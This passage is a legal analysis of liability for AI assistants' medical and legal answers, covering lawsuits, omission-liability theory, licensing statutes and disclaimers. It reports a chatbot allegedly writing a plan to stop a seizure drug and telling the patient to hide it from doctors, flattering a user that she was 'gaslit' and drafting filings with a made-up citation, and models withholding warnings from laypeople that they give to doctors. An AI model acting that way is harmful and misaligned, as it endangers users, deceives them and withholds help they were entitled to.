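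The court may never grant such an order. California law lets a plaintiff prove a design defect by showing that a design's risks outweigh its benefits. Under that test, OpenAI can argue that refusals would hurt the many people its medical answers help.

The second complaint concerns Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old Amazon software engineer with epilepsy who died in February 2026. Her parents sued OpenAI and Altman in October. They allege that GPT-4o wrote a 25-day plan for her to stop taking her seizure drug and told her to hide it from her doctors, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026). EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports that her daily dose of lamotrigine allegedly went from 400 milligrams to zero. Colliander's *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI* (2026) cites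 the family's law firm as saying that the medical examiner recorded the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Such deaths also occur among people who take their medication, so her parents will probably need expert evidence that stopping it caused hers.

The allegations about Wan mainly concern what the chatbot said rather than what it left out. A refusal would have been better than the plan, and a plain warning that stopping the drug could kill her would have been better still.

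Both sets of lawyers argue that OpenAI gave its model a firm limit on reproducing copyrighted material and could have done the same for medicine. The copyright limit is good evidence that a medical block is technically feasible, but much weaker evidence that one is wise, because a person who can't get a warning about a clot from ChatGPT may die, which is a far greater harm than not getting song lyrics.

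Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* describes an earlier suit of this kind, *Turner-Scott v. OpenAI*, in which a family also wants OpenAI to pause its health products. That family, Wan's parents and Winters all allege that ChatGPT practiced medicine without a license. The complaints all give companies a reason to have their assistants say less when answering health questions.

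### The argument for omission liability

David Gringras, a researcher at Harvard's school of public health, thinks a company also takes a legal risk when its chatbot says less. He imagines a woman who tells a chatbot about persistent headaches, failing side vision and unexplained weight loss. These symptoms suggest a pituitary adenoma, a tumor on a gland at the base of the brain, and she needs an urgent scan. The chatbot tells her that headaches are common and that screens strain the eyes. When a doctor describes the same symptoms, it names the tumor and recommends the scan. Gringras bases the contrast on IatroBench, his study of six leading models.

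American law generally doesn't require anyone to rescue a stranger, so a company has no obvious duty to give medical information. But people who choose to help, which lawyers call a voluntary undertaking, must do it with reasonable care. Under Section 323 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, a careless helper is liable for physical harm if the carelessness increased the risk or if the victim relied on the help.

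Two New York cases show how voluntarily helping someone can create liability. In *Zelenko v. Gimbel Bros.* (1935), a woman fell ill in a department store and the staff moved her to its infirmary, where she died six hours later. The store owed her no medical care, but it put her where no passerby would call an ambulance. In *Florence v. Goldberg* (1978), police had posted crossing guards so regularly that parents let their children walk to school alone. The city was liable when a guard was absent and a car struck a child.

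Gringras argues that a reassuring but incomplete reply does what the infirmary did. Before she asked, the woman was worried and might have seen a doctor. Afterward, she believes something knowledgeable has assessed her, and she stops worrying. On this account, such a reply can leave her worse off than no reply, even if every sentence in it is true.

Gringras also makes an argument from product liability. A plaintiff who alleges a design defect often has trouble proving that a safer design was feasible. Gringras says the company here already runs the safer design, because the same model gives doctors the full answer. He adds that a company can defend a wrong diagnosis as an unforeseeable accident, but not a deliberate policy of withholding information. He compares such a policy to Ford's conduct over the Pinto in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981). Ford knew the car's fuel tank could rupture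 in a collision and decided that a repair of about $11 per car would cost more than paying the victims. It ended up owing punitive damages.

### Would a company owe the duty?

Gringras argues that a company is liable only for the help it actually gave, in reply to the objection that every encyclopedia and search engine would become liable for every medical fact it left out. A search engine returns links, while an assistant writes paragraphs about the user's own symptoms. The distinction is reasonable, and it fits the rule in *Winter* that a publisher can take on a duty it would not otherwise have.

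Gringras is less convincing about the rest of *Winter*. He expects companies to cite the case, and answers that the ruling depended on Putnam's passive role. That is a fair reading of the negligence ruling, which was about what publishers must check. But Sneed rejected strict liability because ideas are not products, and that reason would also apply to a book's author. Gringras also says Conway held that a chatbot is a product, but leaves out her exception for ideas. A company could argue that the missing sentence about a tumor is the kind of content she excluded. A plaintiff would do better to attack the chatbot's general tendency to tell laypeople less, because that looks more like a design feature.

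The undertaking rule has another weakness as a way to encourage candor: the duty begins only when a company starts to help, so the company can avoid it by declining at the outset. Gringras calls full disclosure the only position that doesn't attract liability from one side or the other, but he also notes that early chatbots refused health questions outright. A company that did so again would lose users, perhaps many, but would face little risk of liability under Section 323. The rule therefore gives companies a reason to replace vague reassurance with either a complete answer or an open refusal. It also covers only physical harm, so it doesn't help the tenant.

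### Would the missing warning have changed anything?

A plaintiff must show that the omission caused the injury, which means showing what the user would have done if the chatbot had given her the missing information. To illustrate why this matters with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 women with a clot in the leg ask the calf question, and 1% of those who see a doctor that day die, compared with 10% of those who don't.

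| What the assistant writes | Women who see a doctor that day | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| A vague, reassuring reply | 400 | 64 |
| Nothing | 600 | 46 |
| A candid warning | 900 | 19 |

The ordinary rule requires a family to prove that the woman would more likely than not have survived without the company's mistake. Gringras measures the harm of a false reassurance against silence, which makes the reply account for 18 of the 64 deaths, or 28%, so the family loses. If the reply is instead compared with a candid warning, it accounts for 45 of the 64, or 70%, and the family wins. A design defect claim uses this second comparison because the candid warning is the safer design. If these numbers are roughly realistic, a design defect claim is the better way to sue over an omission.

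Gringras points to doctrines that relax the ordinary rule. In *Hamil v. Bashline* (1978), Pennsylvania's highest court let a patient's family rely on evidence that a hospital had increased the risk of death. He reads this as removing the need to prove that the mistake made the difference, but the court still left the jury to decide whether the added risk was a substantial factor in the death. In *Herskovits v. Group Health Cooperative* (1983), Washington's highest court allowed recovery after a late diagnosis cut a patient's chance of survival from 39% to 25%. But a California appeals court rejected claims for a lost chance in *Dumas v. Cooney* (1991), which is a difficulty for his theory because Winters and Wan's parents both sued in California.

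A chatbot conversation leaves an exact transcript, which gives plaintiffs better evidence than they often have against doctors, since patients and doctors often disagree about what the doctor said. Lawyers can also put the victim's question to the model as if a doctor were asking, and compare the reply with the one the victim got. They would need access to the version the victim used, and they should run the test many times because a model's answers to the same question can vary.

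### Is the doctor's answer safe for everyone?

The design claim depends on the assumption that an answer suitable for a doctor would also be safer for a layperson. A doctor who reads "pituitary mass" can test the patient's vision and order blood tests before alarming her, while a layperson can only worry or book an appointment. The experiment by Bean and colleagues suggests that a model's knowledge is a poor predictor of what a layperson will take from its answers. The fuller answer may also lead many healthy people to get scans they don't need.

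Gringras replies that a company can deal with panic by adding context and stating the uncertainty honestly. He adds that if laypeople could not handle medical facts without a doctor present, pharmacy labels and public health campaigns would have to go too. He also notes that withholding does the most harm to people who have no doctor to ask. These are good arguments against blanket withholding, but they don't show that the doctor's version is the right alternative. A candid reply to the woman with the headaches would be shorter and more practical: these three symptoms together can come from a growth near the brain, most such growths are treatable, and she should ask for a scan this week. The doctor's version proves that the model had the knowledge to write such a reply. A plaintiff would still need evidence that such replies leave laypeople better off overall.

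The contrast between the two replies may also be weaker evidence of what the model had concluded than Gringras suggests. A list of possible diagnoses for a doctor can include a tumor as something to rule out. The comparison with Ford works only if the model identified a fatal condition and hid it, and such a list doesn't show that.

No court has yet adopted the theory. Winters's lawyers bring a claim for negligent undertaking, but against Altman for allegedly rushing GPT-4o's safety testing, not against OpenAI for leaving out a warning. Gringras says he cannot predict whether judges will accept his argument. A company lawyer can therefore cite several lawsuits over what ChatGPT told people about their health, but no judgment against an AI company because its assistant withheld an answer.

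## How do licensing laws separate information from advice?

Giving professional advice without a license can break the law even if the advice is correct and hurts nobody. In most American states, anyone may explain the law or describe a disease in general terms, but only a licensed professional may apply that knowledge to a particular person's case. People often ask AI assistants about their own cases, so a company worried about this rule has a reason to keep its assistant's answers general.

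### Two questions about an eviction notice

Suppose a tenant in New York is behind on her rent, and her landlord sends her a notice giving her ten days to pay or leave. If she asked an AI assistant what the law requires of such a notice, it could correctly reply that New York landlords must generally give at least 14 days before suing for unpaid rent. That is general information, which anyone may publish.

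She could instead ask whether the notice she received is valid. A candid adviser would say that it probably isn't, because it gives her ten days rather than the required 14, and that she should raise this if the landlord takes her to court. The adviser would add that she still owes the rent and that the landlord can start again with a proper notice. This is legal advice because it applies the rule to her notice and recommends what to do. Someone who gives it without a license risks breaking New York law, even though the only extra skill required is comparing the two numbers.

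A cautious company could have its assistant answer both questions by reciting the 14-day rule and suggesting a lawyer. No licensing board will pursue it for being too vague. This tenant can probably compare two numbers herself, but she would have more trouble if the notice gave her the full 14 days and demanded late fees along with the rent, or if the landlord had left the notice with a neighbor. The general rules on those points are long, and she would need somebody to tell her which one matters.

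States typically reserve medical diagnosis and treatment for licensed professionals. In medicine, the rule does less damage to candor when a general statement can convey most of the warning. "Swelling in one leg after a long flight can mean a blood clot" is information, and it tells the woman with the sore calf nearly everything she needs to hear. The plan that ChatGPT allegedly wrote for Bowen Wan to stop a seizure drug is much closer to treatment. A company that followed the rule would have blocked the plan but could still have given her a general warning about stopping the drug.

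The line between legal information and legal advice can be fine, as a New York lawsuit shows. Upsolve, a nonprofit, wants to train people who aren't lawyers, such as the Reverend John Udo-Okon, to give New Yorkers sued over debts free, individual advice on filling in the form that answers the suit. Judge Lewis Kaplan ruled against Upsolve in March 2026, in an opinion that The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Upholds New York's Limits on Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2026) reprints at length. He wrote that Upsolve may post its whole training guide online, including its advice on when to raise each defense, but that its volunteers may not tell a particular person which defenses to raise.

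Kaplan's reason was that people are most likely to rely on incompetent or dishonest advice when it concerns their own case. He is probably right, but that is also when good advice helps them most.

### What a license is supposed to guarantee

Licensing is meant first to ensure competence. Kaplan points to law school, exams and a character check, which keep out the ignorant and the unscrupulous. An AI model could at least take the exams, and according to Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*, OpenAI told users in its marketing that ChatGPT could pass the bar exam. But an exam tests what the model knows, and the experiment by Bean and colleagues showed that this is a poor guide to what users get out of it.

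A license also makes the adviser accountable, because a lawyer who gives reckless advice can lose her license and her livelihood. A chatbot is not licensed, and it is still uncertain when an injured user can collect damages from the company behind it.

The third purpose is loyalty. Kaplan worried that an untrained adviser might take on a client despite a conflict of interest. Lawyers and doctors have detailed duties concerning such conflicts, while an AI company may earn more from a user who enjoys the conversation than from one who hears bad news and logs off.

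The line between information and advice serves these purposes only roughly. The law allows a company with an incompetent model and a strong interest in misleading people to publish general information, but forbids a company with an excellent model and no such interest to tell the tenant that her notice is too short.

### Disclaimers that change the legal result

Texas lets companies sell legal software if it carries a disclaimer. In January 1999 a federal judge in Dallas barred the sale of *Quicken Family Lawyer*, a program that asked users questions and filled in wills, leases and other documents, because he held that selling it was unauthorized practice of law. Within months the Texas legislature changed the definition of law practice to exclude selling or displaying books, forms, software and similar products, so long as they state clearly and conspicuously that they are no substitute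 for an attorney's advice. An appeals court then threw out the order against the program.

The Texas exemption covers software in general, so it plausibly covers AI assistants, though the legislators had form-filling programs in mind. If it does, an assistant can tell a Texas tenant outright that her notice is invalid, as long as the answer includes the required boilerplate disclaimer. The disclaimer adds a line and need not weaken the rest of the answer. A company that serves all 50 states may still write its answers to comply with the strictest state's law.

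Medical device law gives companies a different reason to use disclaimers. Under federal law, software can be a medical device if its maker intends people to use it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges this from evidence such as advertising, labels and design. The same model could therefore be regulated as a device if a company sells it for detecting blood clots, but not if the company sells it as a general assistant. This encourages companies to describe their assistants modestly and say they are not for diagnosis, although that statement won't help much if the rest of the evidence contradicts it.

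In 2016 Congress exempted from device law some software that makes recommendations to health professionals, provided the professionals can check the basis for the recommendations themselves. It created no matching exemption for software that recommends treatment to patients. Device law thus gives companies a reason to let an assistant tell doctors more than it tells patients. Gringras wants courts to treat that difference as evidence against the companies.

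So far the FDA has mostly left general-purpose chatbots alone. When it issued revised guidance on health software in January 2026, its commissioner, Marty Makary, said that companies could offer software without FDA regulation if it simply provides information. Licensing laws draw much the same distinction. A company that promoted its chatbot as a way to get a diagnosis would have less reason to expect the same treatment.

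### An insurer sues OpenAI for practicing law

A lawsuit in Chicago may show whether the old licensing laws apply to AI companies. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) summarizes the allegations of the plaintiff, the insurer Nippon Life Insurance Company of America. In January 2024, Graciela Dela Torre settled a claim for long-term disability benefits and signed a release. A year later, she asked her lawyer about reopening the case, and he told her that the release prevented it. She allegedly uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether she had been "gaslit", and it agreed that she had.

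A woman fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write a motion to reopen her case. More than 60 filings in two lawsuits followed, all allegedly written by ChatGPT and at least one containing a made-up citation. Nippon puts the cost of responding at $300,000, according to the Daily Journal's *ChatGPT on trial*.

In its complaint, Nippon Life (2026) accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, practicing law without a license, and aiding Dela Torre's abuse of the courts. It seeks $10 million in punitive damages and a permanent order barring OpenAI from practicing law in Illinois, the National Law Review reports. It also cites OpenAI's policy against relying on ChatGPT for legal advice as evidence that the company knew about the risk.

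Two Illinois statutes might apply. The Attorney Act, from the mid-1800s, bars unlicensed people from practicing law, and a 1917 statute bans corporations from providing legal services to customers. Kalish calls the 1917 statute the obvious fit, but Nippon pleaded only the Attorney Act. The judge may therefore have to decide whether a law written for unlicensed individuals covers a company whose software drafts legal briefs.

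OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case in May 2026. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, it argued that ChatGPT "is not a person" and neither has nor uses any legal knowledge or skill. The company also called ChatGPT a helpful tool that "advances access to justice", according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*. On this view, Dela Torre had every right to represent herself and to use a tool to do so, and she had agreed not to treat its output as a substitute for professional advice.

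Kalish thinks OpenAI wants to benefit from two conflicting positions. The positions may be legally compatible, because being very useful doesn't stop a product from being a tool, but a user deciding how far to trust an answer will find them harder to reconcile. Nippon replies that OpenAI trained the model and is responsible for what it does. The case was still pending in October 2026.

If ChatGPT had told Dela Torre that her lawyer was right, the release was binding, and more filings would waste everyone's money, it would also have been applying the law to her case. On Nippon's theory, that reply would have been unlicensed practice too, though nobody would have sued over it. The problem with the answer she allegedly got is that it was flattering and wrong, but that makes no difference under the licensing statute. *Designed to Cross* treats the dispute as really a product liability case. That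 approach is better for candor because a plaintiff would have to explain what was wrong with the design.

### Posing as a professional or doing the work

A state can forbid an AI product from posing as a professional or from doing a professional's work. California took the first approach in AB 489, which took effect in January 2026. Companies that develop or deploy AI may not use titles, letters or phrases that imply a licensed health professional is providing the care or advice. The ban covers both advertising and what the chatbot writes. Under this law, an assistant can discuss the sore calf in any amount of detail, as long as it doesn't call itself a doctor. This helps candor, since people need to know who or what is advising them.

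Illinois went further in a 2025 law on therapy. Nobody may offer therapy to the public there, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for paperwork but may not let it conduct therapeutic conversations with their clients, and the state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation. A chatbot could violate this law even if it said in every message that it was a machine. The statute exempts self-help and educational materials that don't claim to be therapy, so it still distinguishes information from advice. An assistant can safely explain what panic attacks are, but a company faces more legal risk if the assistant works out why a particular user panics before work and what she should do about it.

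New York's legislature has considered both approaches in a single bill. As first introduced in April 2025, S7263 would have made businesses liable if their chatbots gave any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would count as unlicensed practice if a person gave it. People could have sued for their losses. An AI committee of the New York State Bar Association endorsed the bill in a *Memorandum in Support* (2026).

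Oliver Roberts, who teaches law and leads a law firm's AI practice, criticized this version in Bloomberg Law's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026). He argued that an operator could be liable even if it clearly disclosed that its chatbot wasn't a lawyer. Because the bill didn't define "substantive", he expected companies to disable anything close to legal help. He thought people representing themselves would lose the most, and lawyers might enjoy a windfall. In *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, the law firm Perkins Coie similarly wrote that companies might filter or abandon health and legal chatbots. Neither had data to support the prediction, but it follows from the incentives.

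Roberts wanted a narrow law against false claims of licensure instead, and in May 2026 the bill's sponsors amended it to be close to that. As amended, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) would forbid an operator to "knowingly permit" its chatbot to impersonate a licensed practitioner in ways that would be illegal for a person. The ban covers lawyers, doctors, nurses, psychologists and several other professions. The bill no longer allows private suits. The attorney general would enforce it, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, and an operator would not be liable if a user deliberately got around its safeguards.

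Both versions of the bill would require operators to tell people that they are talking to an AI, and neither would let operators use that disclosure to escape liability. The original bill would therefore have punished operators for honest answers from honestly labeled chatbots. The provision makes more sense in the amended bill, because small print shouldn't excuse an operator whose chatbot claims to be a doctor. But the amended bill defines illegal impersonation partly by reference to laws against unlicensed practice, so an attorney general might argue that a chatbot impersonates a lawyer whenever it gives a full legal opinion. A company afraid of that argument would still make its chatbot hedge.

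The Senate sent the bill to its Rules Committee on June 5, 2026, according to LegiScan's *Imposes liability for damages caused by a chatbot impersonating certain licensed professionals* (2025), and it was still there in September. The Assembly's version reached its third reading on June 1.

### Free speech and professional advice

The First Amendment limits how far American states can go in licensing advice, because advice usually consists of words. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Securities and Exchange Commission tried to stop Christopher Lowe from publishing investment newsletters after it had revoked his registration as an adviser. The Supreme Court let him publish because his newsletters gave every subscriber the same advice, so they fell under the investment adviser statute's exception for genuine publications.

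Justice Byron White agreed with the result but preferred to rest it on the Constitution. He thought that people practice a profession, which the government may license, when they exercise judgment for a client based on that client's circumstances, but not when they address the public at large. His concurrence isn't binding, but many courts have used it. AI assistants don't fit his distinction well, because OpenAI offers the same product to everyone, as Lowe did, but ChatGPT writes each reply for one person.

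In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to treat professional speech as a separate category with weaker First Amendment protection. California had required notices at pregnancy centers, many of which opposed abortion. Licensed centers had to mention state-funded services that included abortion, and unlicensed centers had to state that they were unlicensed. The Court ruled for the centers on both notices. It found that California had not shown a real need for the unlicensed centers' notice, which was also too burdensome. States can usually require businesses to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts, but a required disclaimer can be unconstitutional if it is unjustified or too burdensome.

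Upsolve has had less success with its case. In 2022, a judge blocked New York from enforcing its licensing rules against the nonprofit. A federal appeals court lifted that order in September 2025, in an opinion by Sullivan (2025). It agreed that the rules regulate speech, but considered them neutral about content and told the trial court to apply a more lenient test. In the trial court, Kaplan then dismissed the suit without taking evidence. On March 30, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to review the 2025 ruling, as Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group's Free Speech Suit* (2026) reported. Upsolve has appealed the dismissal, and Berry and Greenberg (2026) supported the appeal in June in *Brief for Amicus Curiae Cato Institute in Support of Plaintiffs-Appellants and Reversal*.

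One day after turning Upsolve away, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) for Kaley Chiles, a licensed counselor who had challenged a Colorado law that bars counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Chiles uses only conversation in her counseling. By eight votes to one, the Court held that the law, as applied to her, restricted speech because of its viewpoint, and that the lower courts should have applied a much stricter test.

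On June 2, a Colorado trial judge approved an agreed order that stops the state from enforcing the law against Chiles's talk therapy while the lawsuit proceeds, according to The Gazette's *Judge approves injunction for Colorado Springs counselor after SCOTUS rules* (2026). Colorado has also changed its definition of conversion therapy, effective July 1, and the two sides disagreed about what that meant for her.

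The *Chiles* opinion gives ordinary licensing more room than some critics suggest. Bloomberg Law's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* argues that the ruling dramatically shrinks the power to limit what professionals say. But Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote in the opinion that licensing laws have traditionally dealt with a person's qualifications and have not dictated a point of view. Justice Elena Kagan added that a viewpoint-neutral law would raise "a different and more difficult question". New York's rule against unlicensed legal advice looks neutral in this way. A rule requiring AI assistants to take a particular side on a disputed treatment would be much more likely to be struck down.

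Gorsuch also contrasted Colorado's law with malpractice suits, in which a patient must prove that careless advice caused an injury. He thought this requirement might protect speech enough. His reasoning suggests that states can more easily defend laws that make advisers pay for harm than laws that forbid opinions in advance.

AI companies may have one argument that Upsolve lacked. Kaplan stressed that New York restricts legal advice without prohibiting it, because anyone can qualify for a license. An AI model can't attend law school or pass a character check, so the requirement effectively bans it from giving legal advice. But a company would first have to persuade a court that its model's output is protected speech, which Judge Conway declined to hold in the Garcia case. The company might do better to rely on its users' right to receive the advice.

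### People who have no professional to ask

Shapiro and Burrus, who support Upsolve, write in *Amicus Brief* that debt collection makes up a quarter of the cases filed in New York's courts. They write that many of these suits seek money the person doesn't owe, and that people who fail to respond properly lose by default. There aren't enough lawyers to help them, so a rule that only lawyers may advise them often leaves them without any advice.

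Groups that work with poor clients disagree about the remedy. Public Citizen's *Second Circuit Vacates Preliminary Injunction Against Application of Unlawful Practice Law* reports that legal services organizations, consumer law experts and civil rights groups supported New York, while the NAACP and the National Center for Access to Justice supported Upsolve. One good reason to side with the state is that people who can't afford a lawyer will also struggle to sue over bad advice. Kaplan noted that New York already allows a middle course, in which volunteers who have completed two semesters of law school can give advice if a lawyer-run program supervises their work.

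People without lawyers are already using AI in court cases, whatever the licensing rules require. Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of court filings by people representing themselves. That figure doesn't show how many of them were better off. Dela Torre isn't a good example of the access problem, because she had a lawyer who had allegedly given her the correct answer. Her opponent and the court bore much of the burden of her ignoring him.

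How strict licensing rules should be depends largely on what happens to people who get no advice. Someone who ignores a debt suit will probably lose by default, so a mediocre adviser can do little further harm and may well save her from paying money she doesn't owe. A patient whose medication controls her epilepsy is fairly safe if she changes nothing, but one bad answer can kill her. Licensing laws mostly treat both as people who need a professional. An assistant that plainly names the defense the debtor should raise is probably worth the risk of error, even if nobody with a license takes responsibility for the advice. The safest candid answer for the patient is a firm warning not to change the dose before she has spoken to her doctor.

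## Can a company disclaim responsibility for its assistant's answers?

In Texas, a company can probably let its assistant tell a tenant outright that her eviction notice is invalid, as long as a disclaimer comes with the answer. If disclaimers protected companies that well everywhere, companies would have much less legal reason to hedge their assistants' answers. Courts enforce some disclaimers, but they often refuse when the reader had little choice about relying on the advice, and they are especially reluctant when someone was physically injured.

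### What companies tell their users

For about a year, OpenAI's rules appeared to forbid one of the most common uses of ChatGPT, getting advice that requires a license. Read literally, the October 2025 rule in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) barred the tenant from asking ChatGPT on her own whether her notice was valid. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a client note from the law firm Baker Donelson, describes the rule as essentially an attempt to limit liability. Oliver Roberts, the critic of New York's chatbot bill, told Bloomberg Government that OpenAI might countersue a user who accused it of malpractice, because the user had broken its terms.

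The current version, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), took effect on November 20, 2026, and instead prohibits "building or offering AI tools that provide others with tailored advice" of this kind without a licensed professional. It also forbids customers to imply that the AI holds professional credentials. The tenant can now ask ChatGPT about her own notice without breaking the rule, and ChatGPT will still advise her, but a startup that sells an eviction adviser built on OpenAI's model may need to involve a lawyer.

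OpenAI probably changed the wording on October 21, 2026, the date of the only entry in its changelog since October 2025. Neither the changelog nor OpenAI's summary, *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), mentions the change.

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) and Google's *Terms of Service* (2026) are the main consumer terms that cover accuracy.

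| Company and effective date | Instruction to users | Limit on damages (whichever is greater) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2026 | Don't treat answers as the sole source of truth or as a substitute for professional advice | $100 or 12 months' fees |
| Anthropic, October 2025 | Don't rely on an answer without independently confirming it | $100 or six months' fees |
| Google, July 2026 | Don't rely on the services for medical, legal, financial or other professional advice, unless a service's own terms allow it | $200 or 12 months' fees |

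Under these terms, a user who lost $10,000, as the tenant did when her assistant misread her lease, could recover at most $240 if they paid OpenAI $20 a month, or $100 if they paid nothing.

Most of this is boilerplate, but Anthropic usefully warns that a wrong answer may look accurate because it is detailed and specific. None of the three documents identifies the kinds of answers most likely to be wrong.

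The terms also forbid or discourage things that the companies plainly expect people to do. Anthropic bars users from relying on Claude for advice about financial products, yet its published instructions to Claude explain how to answer financial questions. OpenAI says in its *Service terms* (2026) that it doesn't intend its products to be used to diagnose or treat illness. In the same document, it sets conditions for ChatGPT for Healthcare and tells clinicians to use their own judgment in decisions about patients. The statement about intended use may help OpenAI under medical device law, which depends partly on what a maker intends, but a woman with a swollen calf can't use it to decide how far to trust the answer she gets. She also can't independently confirm that she has no blood clot without seeing a doctor, which she hoped to avoid.

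OpenAI requires most disputes to go to private arbitration, but lets new users opt out within 30 days. Because arbitrators' decisions don't create precedents, companies that send disputes to arbitration slow the growth of the case law that could show them which answers courts consider careful.

### Two disclaimers that worked

The leading English case on disclaimers for advice is *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1964). An advertising agency had placed large advance orders for a client and would have to pay for them if the client didn't. The agency had its own bank ask the client's bank, Heller, whether the client was financially sound. Heller replied, "without responsibility", that the client was good for its ordinary business and that the sums were larger than it was used to seeing. The client failed, and the agency lost £17,000.

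The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted that careless advice can create liability even without a contract. But the agency lost because of the disclaimer. Estates Gazette's *Smith v Eric S Bush (a firm)* reprints Lord Reid's explanation that someone who knows another person is relying on his skill has three choices. He can decline to answer, answer while making clear that he accepts no responsibility, or simply answer, in which case he accepts some responsibility for taking care.

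A disclaimer can help candor by letting an adviser speak freely who would otherwise stay silent, but Heller didn't speak very freely even with one. Its remark about the sums was a hint that a banker might have understood better than an advertising agency. The client was Heller's own customer, so the bank had a reason for discretion that no disclaimer could remove.

The bargain was also unusually fair. *Absence of Negligence in Hedley Byrne v Heller* points out that the agency's bank had asked for the reference on the understanding that Heller would take no responsibility for it. Both sides were businesses, the reference was free, and the letter itself contained the disclaimer. A person who clicks "I agree" before typing her first question to an AI assistant makes a much less deliberate choice.

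Warnings helped OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). A journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize the complaint in a lawsuit. ChatGPT falsely told him that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of fraud and embezzlement (Covington, *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI*, 2025). Walters sued for defamation. On May 19, 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of a Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI without a trial (Bar and Bench, *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*).

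Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) lists three grounds for Cason's ruling, and the first is the most relevant to disclaimers. In Georgia, a statement is defamatory only if readers could reasonably take it as describing actual facts. Cason found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken ChatGPT's answer that way. She relied partly on OpenAI's repeated warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes, according to a commentary from the think tank AEI. ChatGPT had also told Riehl that it couldn't open his link to the complaint and had no information about the period when the suit was filed. He found out within about an hour and a half that the accusation was untrue, and he never published it, the ABA Journal reported.

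The general warnings were boilerplate, since Riehl would have seen them whatever he asked. The statement about the link was much more useful because it gave him a reason to doubt this particular summary. A candid adviser would have stopped there instead of inventing a summary. Because the case involved both kinds of warning, it is unclear from Cason's ruling whether boilerplate alone would have been enough.

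The ruling is also a weak guide to cases about advice. Riehl had used ChatGPT before and could check its claim against the real complaint, while the woman with the sore calf has no such document. Defamation depends on what readers believe about someone else, and Riehl didn't believe the claim for long, whereas someone who follows bad medical advice has usually believed it. Other courts also don't have to follow a Georgia trial judge's ruling.

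### A disclaimer that failed

In *Smith v. Bush* (1990), the House of Lords refused to enforce a disclaimer against a buyer of a modest house in Norwich. When Jean Smith applied for a mortgage, she paid the lender £36.89 for an inspection and signed a form stating that the surveyor accepted no responsibility to her. The surveyor reported that the house needed no essential repairs, and she bought it for £18,000. He had noticed that the first-floor chimney breasts were missing, but he didn't check whether anything still supported the chimneys. Eighteen months later, bricks from the chimneys fell through the roof into the main bedroom. A judge awarded Smith about £4,380.

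The surveyors relied on the disclaimer. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business could not exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence, and could exclude liability for other losses only if that was reasonable. In a companion case, a lower court had held that the Act did not apply because a disclaimer stops the duty of care from arising, so there is no liability to exclude. Lord Templeman rejected this reasoning because it would have made the Act useless, since any business could have escaped it by announcing in advance that it owed its customers no duty of care.

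The surveyors' lawyer also argued that if surveyors couldn't disclaim liability, they would become more cautious, "produce more gloomy reports", face more bad claims and charge higher fees. Lord Templeman didn't dispute that some of this might happen, but thought the argument was inconsistent with the purpose of the Act. Surveyors knew that 90% of buyers relied on the lender's valuation, and many buyers couldn't afford a second one, as Estates Gazette reports.

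There was reason to expect less gloom than the lawyer predicted. The surveyor already owed the lender the same duty of care over the same valuation, and the lender wanted a realistic figure because it would have lost business if a surveyor undervalued every house. No one like the lender reads an AI assistant's answer, so if the assistant becomes too gloomy, only the user is likely to complain, and she may not notice.

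Lord Griffiths said that judges deciding whether a disclaimer is reasonable should consider, among other things, whether the two sides had equal bargaining power, whether the person could practically have gone elsewhere for advice, how difficult the task was, and who was better able to insure against the loss. The result therefore depends on who asked for the advice. *Stevenson v Nationwide Building Society* (2021) summarizes a 1984 case in which a judge upheld a similar disclaimer because the buyer was himself an estate agent.

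By the same reasoning, an English judge might enforce an AI company's disclaimer against a property lawyer who asked about a lease, but not against a tenant who had no other adviser. The company could reasonably reply that the tenant may have paid nothing, whereas Mrs. Smith paid a fee, and that insurance for AI errors is hard to buy. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 now governs most terms and notices that British businesses use with consumers. It keeps the ban on excluding liability for injuries caused by negligence and makes unfair terms unenforceable.

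### Limiting the job instead of the responsibility

Lord Templeman allowed surveyors to limit what they undertook to do. He adopted another judge's description of a mortgage valuation as a visual inspection that takes about half an hour and doesn't include lifting carpets. A surveyor isn't liable for missing a defect whose signs are hidden. But if he sees a specific reason to suspect one, he must investigate, even if that means lifting the carpet.

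A disclaimer that explains an assistant's specific limits is better than "use at your own risk". Suppose a woman tells an assistant that she has recently taken a flight and that one calf is swollen. The assistant can't feel her leg or order a scan. If it tells her so and explains why that matters, it describes its limits honestly and gives her a reason to see someone who can do both. This doesn't excuse it for ignoring what she said. The flight and the swelling in one calf are reasons to suspect a blood clot, so a careful assistant would ask whether she is short of breath.

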